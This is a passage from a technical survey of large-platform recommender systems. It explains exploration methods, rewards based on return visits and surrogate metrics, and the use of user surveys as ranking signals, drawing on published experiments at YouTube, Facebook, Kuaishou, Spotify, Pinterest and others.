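A second test therefore divided both users and data. YouTube split its users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups got the usual top-ranked nominations, and the last got sampled ones. YouTube trained one model on data from the 90% group and the unsampled 5%, and another on data from the 90% group and the sampled 5%, so both had the same amount of data and only about a twentieth of it differed. Viewing time was 0.07% higher in the group with sampling. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain after extending sampling to everyone, but they give no figure. The group with sampling differed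 both in what people saw and in what the model learned from. The earlier null result suggests that the difference in data caused the gain, though an effect as small as 0.07% could easily have gone undetected in that earlier test.

### Facebook's four groups

Facebook separated the two effects properly. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploration system for Facebook Watch, a video service with 1.25 billion monthly viewers. The system explores creators instead of single videos because there are far fewer creators.

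The system starts from a network that links users to the creators they have recently engaged with. The Personalized PageRank algorithm takes random walks through this network, moving from a creator to one of that creator's viewers, then to another creator the viewer watches, and so on. The system treats creators that the walks frequently reach as similar to the starting creator. For each user, it collects creators similar to the ones that person watches. It then removes creators the person has engaged with before, creators who post misleading videos, and creators whose exploratory videos drew little engagement overall.

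*Thompson sampling* then chooses among the remaining creators. The system counts how many of a creator's exploratory videos the user engaged with and how many the user ignored. These counts define a probability distribution for the true engagement rate. The system draws one rate at random from each creator's distribution and picks the creator with the highest draw. A creator with 3 engagements from 10 videos has the same observed rate as one with 30 from 100, but the first creator's draws spread about three times as widely, so the system picks that creator more often over creators with higher rates. Each new response narrows the distribution.

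Because the regular ranker tends to demote uncertain videos, a separate blending step reserves about 6% of impressions for them. The four-week experiment independently varied whether users saw exploratory videos and whether the ranking model learned from exploration data. The table compares three groups with a fourth that had neither. The team kept the training sets equal in size. A "strong connection" means a user engaged repeatedly with one creator within a set period.

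| Exploratory videos shown | Exploration data in training | Engagement | Strong connections | Strong connections with new creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% | +0.11% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% | +0.85% |

An ordinary A/B test serves both groups from one model trained on everyone's data. The control group then benefits from the data that exploration collects without being shown the uncertain items, so exploration looks worse than not exploring.

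The 3.50% gain in connections is much larger than the separate effects combined. The model probably needed exploration data to rank exploratory videos well, although Mahajan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found no significant effect on daily or weekly retention. Strong connections are associated with later engagement, but exploration directly promotes new connections, so the retention result is a better guide to long-term value.

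### Uncertainty from a ranker's last layer

Counting successes works for one user and a modest set of creators, but a ranker needs to estimate uncertainty for videos a user has never been shown. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with the *Neural Linear Bandit* on a short-video platform with billions of users, as described in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*.

Their ranker predicts whether a viewer will finish a video. A deep network condenses the features of the user and the video into a list of 128 numbers, $\phi$, and the last layer combines these into a score. The method treats this last step as a linear regression, for which statistics offers an exact measure of uncertainty. During training, the system adds up a matrix over all the logged examples:

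$$A = \epsilon I + \sum_{\tau} \phi_\tau \phi_\tau^\top$$

Here $\epsilon I$ is a tiny constant term that keeps the calculation stable. The variance of the score for a new pair is

$$\sigma^2\, \phi^\top A^{-1} \phi$$

which is small if the log contains many similar examples and large if it contains few. Suppose that $\phi$ had only two numbers, and the log held 1,000 examples of $(1, 0)$ and ten of $(0, 1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the value the team used, the variances would be 0.01 and 1. If the network gave both kinds of video a 50% chance of completion, about two thirds of the draws for the first would fall between 47.5% and 52.5%, and for the second between 27% and 73%. The ranker orders videos by their draws, so the unfamiliar kind sometimes comes out on top.

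Inverting the matrix is expensive, so the system does it once per training run. The mean comes from the network's existing prediction.

The uncertainty estimates are sensible: they were higher for newer and less popular videos (rank correlations of −0.35 and −0.26) and hardly varied with how active a user was. Disagreement among five versions of the model followed much the same pattern. The published algorithm only adds to the matrix, which is a weakness because old examples keep their full weight even after retraining has changed what the 128 numbers represent. The system can therefore become too certain about videos it should test again.

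In a six-week test, positive interactions with fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of topics users engaged with rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users also increased. This metric counts users with at least one interaction that a model trained on survey answers predicts they found satisfying.

To estimate uncertainty, Jeon and colleagues attached an *epinet*, a small network with a random input, to the model that retrieves new videos for Reels. Changing the random input changes the predictions, which provides the draws for Thompson sampling with a small fraction of the computation needed to train 100 separate models. They report higher like and completion rates for new videos. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies Thompson sampling to the choice of thumbnails in a system serving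 millions of users. Each new thumbnail gets a guaranteed share of traffic at first. In one live example, a weak new thumbnail started with 10% of traffic and quickly lost most of it.

### From more discoverable videos to satisfied users

Exploration also changes which videos the system can recommend well. An ordinary test misses this effect too, because if the test group helps a new video find its audience, the control group soon sees that video as well. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos along with the users. One group, 5% of users, can see only one 5% slice of the catalogue, and a second group of the same size can see only a different 5% slice. All videos by one creator go in the same slice.

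To measure the result, they counted the *discoverable corpus*, the number of videos that pass a given number of positive interactions within a given time after exploration ends. A video leaves the exploration program once it has enough positive responses, and only later interactions count, so the measure excludes interactions that came from exposure the program itself provided.

In the first test, the exploring side reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. Within seven days, 119.4% more videos passed 100 interactions than on the other side, and 58.5% more passed 1,000. Over three months, 48.2% more passed 10,000, and 53.8% more passed ten million. With the Neural Linear Bandit in place of reserved slots, the seven-day gains were only 5.33% and 5.66%. The tests had different setups, but the gap is large. A plausible cause is that the bandit only reorders videos the candidate generators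 have already selected, whereas reserved slots guarantee exposure.

Su and colleagues then tested how the size of the corpus affects user experience by hiding a random part of it from each user for four weeks. If they hid 20%, they had the generators nominate 125 videos instead of 100, so the ranker still received about 100. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in the discoverable corpus, and the loss grew over time.

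From this, Su and colleagues infer that a larger corpus would satisfy more users. This inference is the weakest part of their argument, because hiding videos at random removes established favourites, while exploration adds videos whose absence few people have noticed so far. They acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check with an experiment at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Hiding a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer reduced total viewing time by 1.18%, while hiding 5% had no clear effect. This supports the link between catalogue size and engagement, but not a link between catalogue size and return visits.

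Their main result concerns the divided-catalogue design itself. They gave one group of viewers exploratory videos from 70% of creators and another group videos from only 10%, with no other difference. Viewing time on exploratory videos was 12.3% lower in the second group, and completions were 19.0% lower. In a smaller cell, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. A viewer's best match tends to be worse when there are fewer videos to choose from. In the model they fitted, keeping a share $p$ of the catalogue costs

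$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means that exceptionally good matches are more common. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so if the model is right, a huge catalogue offers no protection. Since both sides of Su and colleagues' test had equally thin catalogues, most of this loss should cancel out of the comparison. But a gain of about 50% in so thin a market may not carry over to the full platform.

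Su and colleagues also isolated exploration's effect on the model. They trained one model on logs from users who received exploration and another on logs from users who did not, then served both without exploration. The model trained on exploration logs produced higher user satisfaction, and its lead kept growing over three months.

### Covering several intents on a page

A platform can also be unsure what a person wants at the moment. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, built a final stage for YouTube's home page that spreads its recommendations over several possible intents. The main test used two intents, watching an unfamiliar creator and watching a familiar one. A model retrained every six hours predicts the probability of each intent from signals such as the length of the current session.

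The algorithm fills the page from the top. For each place, it picks the video $j$ with the highest value of

$$s_j \left(\sum_v \Pr(v)\, Q(j \mid v)\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $s_j$ is the score from the earlier stages, $\Pr(v)$ the probability of intent $v$, and $Q(j \mid v)$ the chance that a user with that intent enjoys the video. Before filling the next place, the algorithm assumes that the user rejected the video it has just placed and updates the intents by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the user wants an unfamiliar creator with probability 60%, and the first video would please 30% of people in that mood and nobody else. After an imagined rejection, the probability falls to $0.6 \times 0.7 / (0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4) = 51\%$, and a familiar creator becomes more likely to come next. Taken literally, a simplification in the paper's derivation would cancel this update, so YouTube's system presumably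 calculates it in full.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the user's intents affect a video's score. Daily active users peaked when $\gamma$ was about 0.02, where a video twice as likely to suit those intents scores only 1.4% higher. Raising $\gamma$ further increased diversity and novelty but reduced relevance. At the best setting, daily active users rose by 0.05%, or one extra person for every 2,000, and a composite measure of enjoyment rose by 0.09%. Engagement with unfamiliar creators and the number of topics per user kept rising during the test, but YouTube did not disclose how long it ran. A version that treated each creator as an intent also raised daily active users by 0.05%.

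This helps a person find something new, but a creator who is new to that person may already be famous. The method can therefore widen what each user watches without giving unknown videos their first viewers.

### Language models as a source of new topics

Most exploration methods learn which new interests to try from the platform's own logs, which reflect its past recommendations. Google researchers have used large language models to bring in ideas from outside those logs. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), they grouped short videos into 761 topics and had a model propose a new topic for each of the 579,121 ordered pairs of topics. The platform looks up a pair of topics from a user's history in the resulting table, and its usual recommender picks videos from the proposed topic. The researchers fine-tuned the model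 on ten examples per topic to keep popular topics from dominating. In live tests, the method recommended more unfamiliar topics than the platform's existing exploration systems, and people responded to them better.

*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that adds a second language model to judge the proposals. The first model generates five times as many topics as the platform needs, and the second, trained on how groups of users responded to earlier proposals, selects the best. This made the recommendations slightly less novel, but it raised the share of videos that people watched with apparent interest and the number of topics they engaged with.

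By 2026, Google was using a language model to describe each user's interests and suggest new ones. The model ran in the background after a visit. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a test of more than 30 days on a video platform with billions of users. Watch time rose by 0.04%, active users by 0.03% and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. These gains combine the effects of suggesting new interests and summarizing old ones better.

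Videos from the new interests got 41% fewer impressions than videos from the summaries, yet people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranker is poor at surfacing novel content. They may be right, but a ranker that let through only the best of the new videos would produce the same pattern. Showing users a random sample of the rejected videos would distinguish the two explanations.

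### Who pays, who gains and what stays wrong

Exploration gives a good video a way to recover from a bad start. This helps reduce exposure concentration, and the reserved-slot test is the best evidence that it does. But in that test, the number of successful videos grew by about half at every level from 10,000 interactions to ten million, so attention among the successful videos stayed about as unequal as before. Facebook's system, by contrast, spread impressions more evenly over subtopics.

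Viewers who see exploratory videos bear the downside of gathering the information, while everyone whose recommendations come from the improved model benefits. Creators also benefited in Su and colleagues' test, where those in the exploring group went on to produce more videos that found an audience. Conversely, Shen and colleagues found that when a thin market cut creators' exploratory viewing time by 32.1%, submissions fell by 2.4%.

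The evidence that gains last is encouraging but covers only short periods. Several effects grew during tests of up to three months, whereas a novelty effect would have faded. Other reports cover much less time. *DEGR* (2026) describes a seven-day test on the home page of the Chinese retailer JD, where a measure of clicks rose by 1.22% with a constraint that encourages exploration and by 0.72% without it. Reported effects on return visits are small. At Kuaishou, *ConAlign* (2026), which balances ordinary training with training corrected for exposure bias, raised daily active users by 0.069%, with a margin of error from 0.01% to 0.13%.

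Exploration does not fix a wrong reward. If the reward is clicks, exploration helps the system find a misleading headline sooner, and each click makes the headline's high estimate more certain. Google ran into a related problem when it first tried to train the topic-proposing model in its two-model system directly on predicted user responses. The model soon kept proposing high-scoring words such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys", and after 5,000 training steps only 2% of its answers were in the required format, down from over 99%. Separating the topic-proposing model from the judging model fixed this, but the judging model still learns from playback. Facebook used a separate quality filter to keep misleading videos out of its exploration. Thompson sampling alone would have counted engagement with those videos as success.

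## Rewarding return visits instead of immediate clicks

A recommender trained on clicks isn't penalized when a misleading headline keeps a reader away the next day. Several platforms have therefore tried to train their recommenders on retention, so that items are ranked higher or lower depending on whether people come back.

### A slow, rare and noisy signal

A click arrives within seconds, but a lasting change in how often someone visits can take months. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a platform with billions of users. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors. When they extended the period to ten months, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks. Some people changed within a month, while others switched between infrequent and frequent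 visits before the change lasted.

Many of the reasons people return to an app have nothing to do with its recommendations. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) lists news events, weekends and existing habits among them. Someone who opens an app ten times a day will probably be back soon whatever it showed them.

It is also hard to tell which recommendation brought a user back. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare measuring one recommendation's long-term effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. The value of a recommendation also depends on later ones. Suggesting a new podcast is worth more if the app reminds the listener when the next episode comes out. But at Spotify, where the three worked on this problem, different teams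 run the home page, search and playlists, each with its own short-term target.

### Estimating the value of a page

The *Q-function* is the quantity that a critic estimates, the total reward to expect after an action. For a page $A$ shown to a user in state $s$, it is

$$Q^\pi(s,A) = R(s,A) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,A)\, V^\pi(s')$$

$R$ is the expected immediate reward, $P(s' \mid s,A)$ is the probability that the user's next state is $s'$, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the value of continuing from there under policy $\pi$. There are too many possible pages to learn about each one separately, as with top-K correction.

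Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, solved this with SlateQ, which they tested on YouTube's home page. They share top-K correction's assumption that a user chooses at most one item from a page, and add that only this item affects the reward and the user's next state. The value of the page is then a weighted average of the values of single items:

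$$Q^\pi(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\, \bar Q^\pi(s,i)$$

Here $P(i \mid s,A)$ is the probability that the user chooses item $i$, and $\bar Q^\pi(s,i)$ is the long-term value if they choose it. Choosing nothing counts as one of the options. Platforms already predict clicks, so they only need to learn one more value per item.

If a user chooses item $i$, which brings an immediate reward $r$, and later sees page $A'$ in state $s'$, training moves the item's estimated value toward

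$$r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\, \bar Q^\pi(s',j)$$

The estimated value of tomorrow's page counts toward the value of today's video, so the system does not have to wait months for the full outcome. Visits can be minutes or weeks apart, so YouTube used a discount of $\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$ for visits at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, where $c$ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight.

Rewarding return visits can reverse a ranking. Suppose a page has room for one video, and a visit tomorrow counts as 40 minutes of viewing.

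| Choice | Click rate | Minutes watched now | Chance of a visit tomorrow | Total value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 12% | 5 | 50% | 25 |
| Video B | 8% | 5 | 70% | 33 |
| Neither video | – | 0 | 60% | 24 |

A page with video A is worth $0.12 \times 25 + 0.88 \times 24 = 24.12$ minutes. A page with video B is worth $0.08 \times 33 + 0.92 \times 24 = 24.72$ minutes. Video A gets more clicks and more viewing today, but the page with video B is worth more when the next visit is included. The difference is only 0.6 minutes because most people click on neither video, even though the videos have large effects on the people who watch them.

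YouTube's live test used a shortcut that multiplies each video's click probability by its long-term value. In the example, video A would score 3.00 and video B 2.64, so A would come first. The shortcut gives A credit for visits that would have happened without A. It works well only if a user who chooses nothing has little future value.

In a three-week test on a small share of users, Ie and colleagues replaced predicted immediate engagement with long-term value in the ranker and kept the same input data and network structure. Engagement time rose consistently and significantly, though they plot the increase without stating an overall percentage. They rewarded engagement over several days, so a return visit added to the reward only through the viewing it brought.

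Continual training helps this method because each new model estimates the value of the policy that produced its data, and the ranker then favours the items with the highest estimates. Repeating this improves the policy, provided the system explores enough and the reward is well chosen.

### Making the wait for the next visit the reward

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, a paper from 2019, argues that satisfied people use a system more often, so the time between visits can reflect satisfaction. Cai and colleagues turned this time into a reward at Kuaishou. Their system tries to minimize

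$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next.

Each time a user requests more videos, the policy sets eight weights that the value model applies to predicted responses such as watch time, likes and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. The system learns weights that people would otherwise set by hand. The discount factor is 0.95 between sessions but 1 within a session, so early requests in a session get as much credit for the user's return as the last one.

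To reduce noise, the team compared each person's actual return time with a prediction. A separate model estimates the probability $p$ that the person will return within a time $T_\beta$, which covers 60% of returns. The reward is

$$\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_\beta}$$

with an upper limit of 3, and lower is better. Suppose $T_\beta$ is 20 hours and two people return after four hours. For a frequent user with $p = 90\%$, the result is 2, which is poor. For an occasional user with $p = 20\%$, it is 0.25, which is good. The team also trained separate policies for very active and less active users, whose habits differ, so that the active group would not dominate the training.

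Because return times arrive so late, Kuaishou added an immediate reward for watch time and interactions and gave it the same weight as the return-time reward in training. In a simulator, counting several future visits instead of only the next one reduced the average return time from 2.00 to 1.96 days. This is some evidence that looking ahead helps, an effect that YouTube's tests of off-policy correction had not isolated.

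The live test lasted more than 100 days and compared the system with an automated search for ranking weights. With the system, people opened the app 0.45% more often, daily active users rose by 0.2%, and retention after seven days rose by 0.063%. The gains grew slowly for 80 days, then rose sharply over the next 20, which Cai and colleagues do not explain. A two-week launch test would have missed most of the effect. But the groups also used different learning methods, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding return visits.

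### Using early signs of a return

A *surrogate* is a quickly measured quantity that predicts a slow outcome. Wang and colleagues at Google looked for surrogates by comparing infrequent visitors who became frequent ones with those who did not. The candidates included how varied people's viewing was, how often they finished an item or spent a long time on it, and how often they came back to the same item or topic. The team added the best predictors to the reward of a reinforcement learning recommender and reported that long-term user experience improved in several live experiments.

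Netflix has long used retention to judge its recommender. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes experiments that focus on whether members stay and on medium-term engagement. Netflix has since published work on designing proxy rewards for long-term satisfaction that its recommender can learn from sooner.

Spotify's surrogate is a new listener's relationship with a podcast. Its *stickiness* model predicts on how many of the next 60 days someone will return to a show after first trying it. The system ranks unfamiliar shows by

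$$P(\text{listen}) \times (1 + \text{stickiness})$$

This formula simplifies the full version, which counts only the listening that a recommendation adds and so avoids the mistake in the YouTube example. There, subtracting the 24 minutes that follow when the user chooses neither video gives A a score of $0.12 \times (25-24) = 0.12$ and B a score of $0.08 \times (33-24) = 0.72$. Spotify can leave out the subtraction for new shows because people rarely find a particular show on their own. Discoveries were about ten times rarer in a group for whom Spotify selected shows but did not display them.

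Spotify first tested the method with a single recommendation per user. Among users whose recommendation depended on which policy was used, the new policy led to fewer first listens than the old one, but 81% more time spent with the recommended show over 60 days. In a nine-week test on one row of the home screen, total podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7% higher. The 81% figure covers only the recommended shows, so the 1.7% is a better guide to the overall effect. Neither figure measures return visits to the app, and some of the podcast listening may have replaced music.

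Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, used a more direct sign of return. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, trained the ranker to predict whether a person would save a Pin and later look at it again. A saved Pin counts as revisited if the person sees it in their own collection on the same day or taps on it there within a week. Taps within a week follow about 9% of saves. The ranker adds the new prediction to its existing value model:

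$$S = \sum_i u_i\, p_i + u_{\text{revisit}}\, p(\text{save and revisit})$$

The team set the new weight at 1.27 times the weight for a save. A save followed by a revisit counts toward both terms, so it is worth more than twice as much as a save alone.

The test ran from April 29 to June 26, 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Active users rose by 0.10% and total time spent by 0.39%. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18%, more than the 0.94% rise in saves, which suggests that the model recommended Pins people were more likely to revisit. The new version also received data on how often people had revisited each Pin before, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

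The reward also tended to increase saves for topics with high predicted revisit rates, such as beauty and architecture, and to reduce them for topics with low rates, such as finance and health. This is reasonable if people save health advice and then forget it. But someone can follow a simple exercise every morning without opening the Pin again, and that save would count as a failure.

### When a surrogate is valid

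A surrogate can replace the real outcome if recommendations affect the outcome only through it. In symbols,

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

where $Y$ is the later outcome, $A$ the recommendation, $S$ the user's state beforehand and $X$ the surrogate. Once $S$ and $X$ are known, knowing which recommendation the person received should not improve the prediction of $Y$. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may use blood pressure as a surrogate for heart attacks. If a drug lowers blood pressure but damages the heart in another way, the trial will give the wrong answer.

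Spotify checked one consequence of this condition. It had trained the stickiness model on people who discovered shows anywhere in the app, including through search, and assumed that people who found shows through a recommendation would behave the same way. In the 60-day test, the model's predictions matched later listening almost perfectly. This strongly supports the assumption, although the test covered only a few shows that editors had picked.

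A surrogate that works at launch can fail because the platform optimizes for it. Suppose that finishing a satisfying video raises the chance of a visit the next day by ten percentage points, while finishing a video that holds back its ending until the last second has no effect. At first, 90 of every 100 finished videos are satisfying, which produces nine extra visits. The system then learns to recommend videos that people finish. After several updates, people finish 120 videos instead of 100, but only 60 are satisfying, which produces six extra visits. The number of finished videos, which is the surrogate, has risen by 20%, while extra visits have fallen by a third. The condition for a valid surrogate never held, because return visits also depended on the kind of video people finished, but this did little harm until optimization changed the mix of videos.

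A platform can re-estimate the relationship from newer data, but it has to wait for the slow outcome. Spotify's stickiness model learns only from discoveries that are more than 60 days old, so a ranker that retrains every day could update 60 times before the first full outcomes arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reduces this problem by predicting the delayed reward from all the information available so far, which lets early signs guide the first decisions and later results correct them.

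Surrogates can also mislead when they only identify people who were going to return anyway. Active Pinterest users save more Pins and visit more often, but that does not prove that an extra save causes an extra visit. To address this, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, compared people's behaviour with their own recent baseline, adjusted for how many Pins they saw. Clicking on Pins and lightly sampling many subjects had seemed to predict more frequent visits, but after the adjustment they predicted fewer. Saves and deeper engagement with varied subjects still predicted more. A recommender that rewarded variety regardless of depth might therefore have encouraged light sampling instead of deeper engagement.

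The same team found that a surrogate that works for one group of users can fail for another. The team penalized Pins that people opened and left within a second without doing anything else. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among less active users. Further analysis suggested a cutoff of half a second for this group. In a month-long test with separate cutoffs, total time spent rose 0.35%, and the numbers of daily and weekly users trended upward in both groups.

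Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, tried to train on cause instead of prediction in product search on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Their system combines predicted clicks, purchases and other responses into a proxy score $P$ for each user, and looks for the combination that maximizes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y((1+\delta)P) - Y(P)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(P)\right]}$$

This is the relative change in a later outcome $Y$, such as spending, when the proxy $P$ rises by a fraction $\delta$. The team calculates $P$ for a fixed number of products shown, because better rankings can also make people browse more. For example, if the platform demotes products that people dislike, each product shown may draw fewer dislikes, but total dislikes may rise because people see more products.

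In a 41-day test, sales were 0.36% higher than with the conventional proxy. But the model that estimates the causal effect learns from ordinary logs, so it can still treat a correlation as causal if keen shoppers have higher proxy scores and spend more for reasons missing from the data. The test is evidence that the method increases sales, but it did not measure whether more people came back.

### How large the live effects are

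Other recent papers report gains of a similar size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou method that rewards lasting relationships between viewers and creators. *SWIM* (2026), also from Kuaishou, uses data on whole sessions to choose among about 70 possible lists of videos. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) adds several estimates of long-term value to Taobao's video ranker, including one for creators.

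| System | Length of test | Effect on return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, return time (Cai and colleagues) | More than 100 days | Daily users +0.2%; seven-day retention +0.063% |
| Kuaishou, viewers and creators | November to December 2024 | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, revisits (Jiang and colleagues) | Two months | Active users +0.10% |
| Pinterest, deeper sessions (Wang and colleagues) | Three to four weeks | Weekly users +0.1% |
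| Kuaishou, choice of lists (*SWIM*) | Seven days | Seven-day retention measure +0.048% |
| Taobao, value of creators (*A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking*) | Several days | Three-day retention measure +0.21% |

Pinterest's revisit test is the strongest recent evidence because it was large, lasted two months, and measured active users directly. The seven-day Kuaishou test had a margin of error from 0.01% to 0.09%, and a week is barely long enough to observe seven-day retention. Effects seen over a few weeks can also reverse later.

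A 0.1% increase matters on a service with 400 million users because it means 400,000 more people. But some papers exaggerate their gains. The paper on viewers and creators equates a 0.021% gain in weekly retention with millions of additional active users. Even on a service with a billion weekly users, that gain would be about 210,000 people.

These results suggest that platforms can reduce one kind of proxy divergence, in which getting more clicks or first listens reduces later use. They provide less evidence of how creators adapt, because the same creators supply both groups in such tests. Creators may, for example, split one story into five parts if platforms reward return visits.

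### Whether returning means that people are satisfied

The industry's case for retention is that people can try a service and leave if it disappoints them. Justin Basilico of Netflix describes a cycle in which enjoyable recommendations keep members subscribed, which lets the company improve the product and make more content. Retention also reflects experiences that a platform may not know how to measure. For example, a viewer's fatigue with repetitive recommendations can show up in the data even if the viewer never explains the problem.

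This argument is strongest for subscriptions. A Netflix member who watches one good film a month can be satisfied and keep paying, so the company does not need that person to visit every day. Kuaishou's reward, by contrast, is higher for a return after ten minutes than for one the next evening, even if the person reopened the app without really wanting to.

The case against rewarding retention is that people also return out of habit or compulsion. Maystre and colleagues say they want to help people form lasting listening habits. This probably benefits someone who looks forward to a weekly podcast. But the log would look the same for someone who enjoys a daily habit and someone who has tried to break it. A platform has a commercial reason to encourage both because, as Zou and Sun explain, it has more chances to sell advertising and memberships when people spend more time on it.

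Platforms can also increase visits without improving the feed. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses which videos and creators Kuaishou mentions in its notifications. The system raised daily active users by 0.181%, almost as much as the return-time reward had. People clicked on 1.577% more of the notifications, so they may have found them more relevant, but visits can also rise when notifications interrupt people without being useful to them.

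Leaving a platform is sometimes the best outcome for a user. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a platform that matches people with jobs. The experiment compared recommendations meant to keep users active with recommendations meant to produce as many matches as possible. It counted users as lost if they had been active in the four weeks before the test but did not log in during it, even if they had stopped looking because they found a good job.

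Platforms can therefore use retention to detect content that drives people away more reliably than harm that keeps them coming back. To tell whether users welcome a habit, a platform needs evidence besides visit records, such as survey answers. Even answers to Meta's survey question about returning can leave the reason for a return unclear.

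## Asking users: surveys as training signals

Platforms survey users because clicks and visits don't show what people thought of the videos they watched. In an *item-level survey*, a platform asks one person one question about one item, such as "Was this video worth your time?" The platform can ask about only a tiny share of views, so it trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in ranking.

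Five of the seven large platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up indicated that they already used such surveys. Pinterest says that asking people directly is an effective way to learn what they consider good quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which also looked at small services such as the non-profit network Sparkable, found that using surveys as recommendation signals is "far from pervasive".

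An early example is YouTube's ranker, described in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), which predicted both engagement (clicks and watch time) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and users' ratings of recommendations). A single network made these predictions by combining several smaller networks, called experts, in a different learned mixture for each prediction. This let the rating predictions draw on patterns learned from clicks without having to follow them. A small side network estimated how much a video's position on the page had contributed to a response, so that the ranker would not overrate videos shown in prominent positions.

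YouTube multiplied the weighted predictions together to get a final score. Suppose the system predicts that people will watch video A for ten minutes and rate it 2 out of 5, and watch video B for six minutes and rate it 4. With equal weights, A scores 20 and B scores 24, so B ranks first despite its shorter watch time. Engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) reports that satisfaction in survey responses rose along with engagement in the live tests. But the tests compared network designs, so they do not show how much the satisfaction data contributed.

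### Choosing a question

A survey can pick up differences that a like cannot. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress. TikTok asks people whether they liked a video. In a separate survey, it asks whether the video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. Kuaishou asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "uncertain" as a third answer, so that people without an opinion don't have to choose one of the other two.

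Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, or between whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Most videos are "worth your time" in some sense, so that question does a poor job of separating good videos from excellent ones. In 2018, YouTube addressed this by making most of the answer choices superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

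Platforms also experiment with wording to find questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality. A platform can then more easily defend demoting certain posts by saying that users consider them poor. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could also use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had decided what it wanted to demote before it asked users, though their answers were still genuine.

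### Who answers

Platforms normally choose at random which views to ask users about. A small fraction of users often accounts for most likes, reports and blocks, and some people report accounts to harm a rival or help a cause. Surveys are harder to manipulate this way, because a creator can ask followers to like a video but can't choose which of them will see the survey question.

Platforms differ in which videos they ask about. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes surveys on a large social platform that could follow any recommended video, including one the person had skipped. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Waiting ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but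 the survey misses most videos that put them off immediately.

Few users answer surveys. Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

The people who do answer also differ from those who don't. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for this with the same idea as off-policy correction. A second model predicts the probability that a person will answer, largely from how many surveys that person has answered before. Each answer then gets the weight

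$$\frac{1}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{survey shown})}$$

Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones. Forty frequent users answer, of whom 30 are satisfied, and ten occasional users answer, of whom five are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%. But each frequent user who answered stands for 25 people, and each occasional user for 100. The weighted rate is therefore

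$$\frac{30 \times 25 + 5 \times 100}{40 \times 25 + 10 \times 100} = 62.5\%$$

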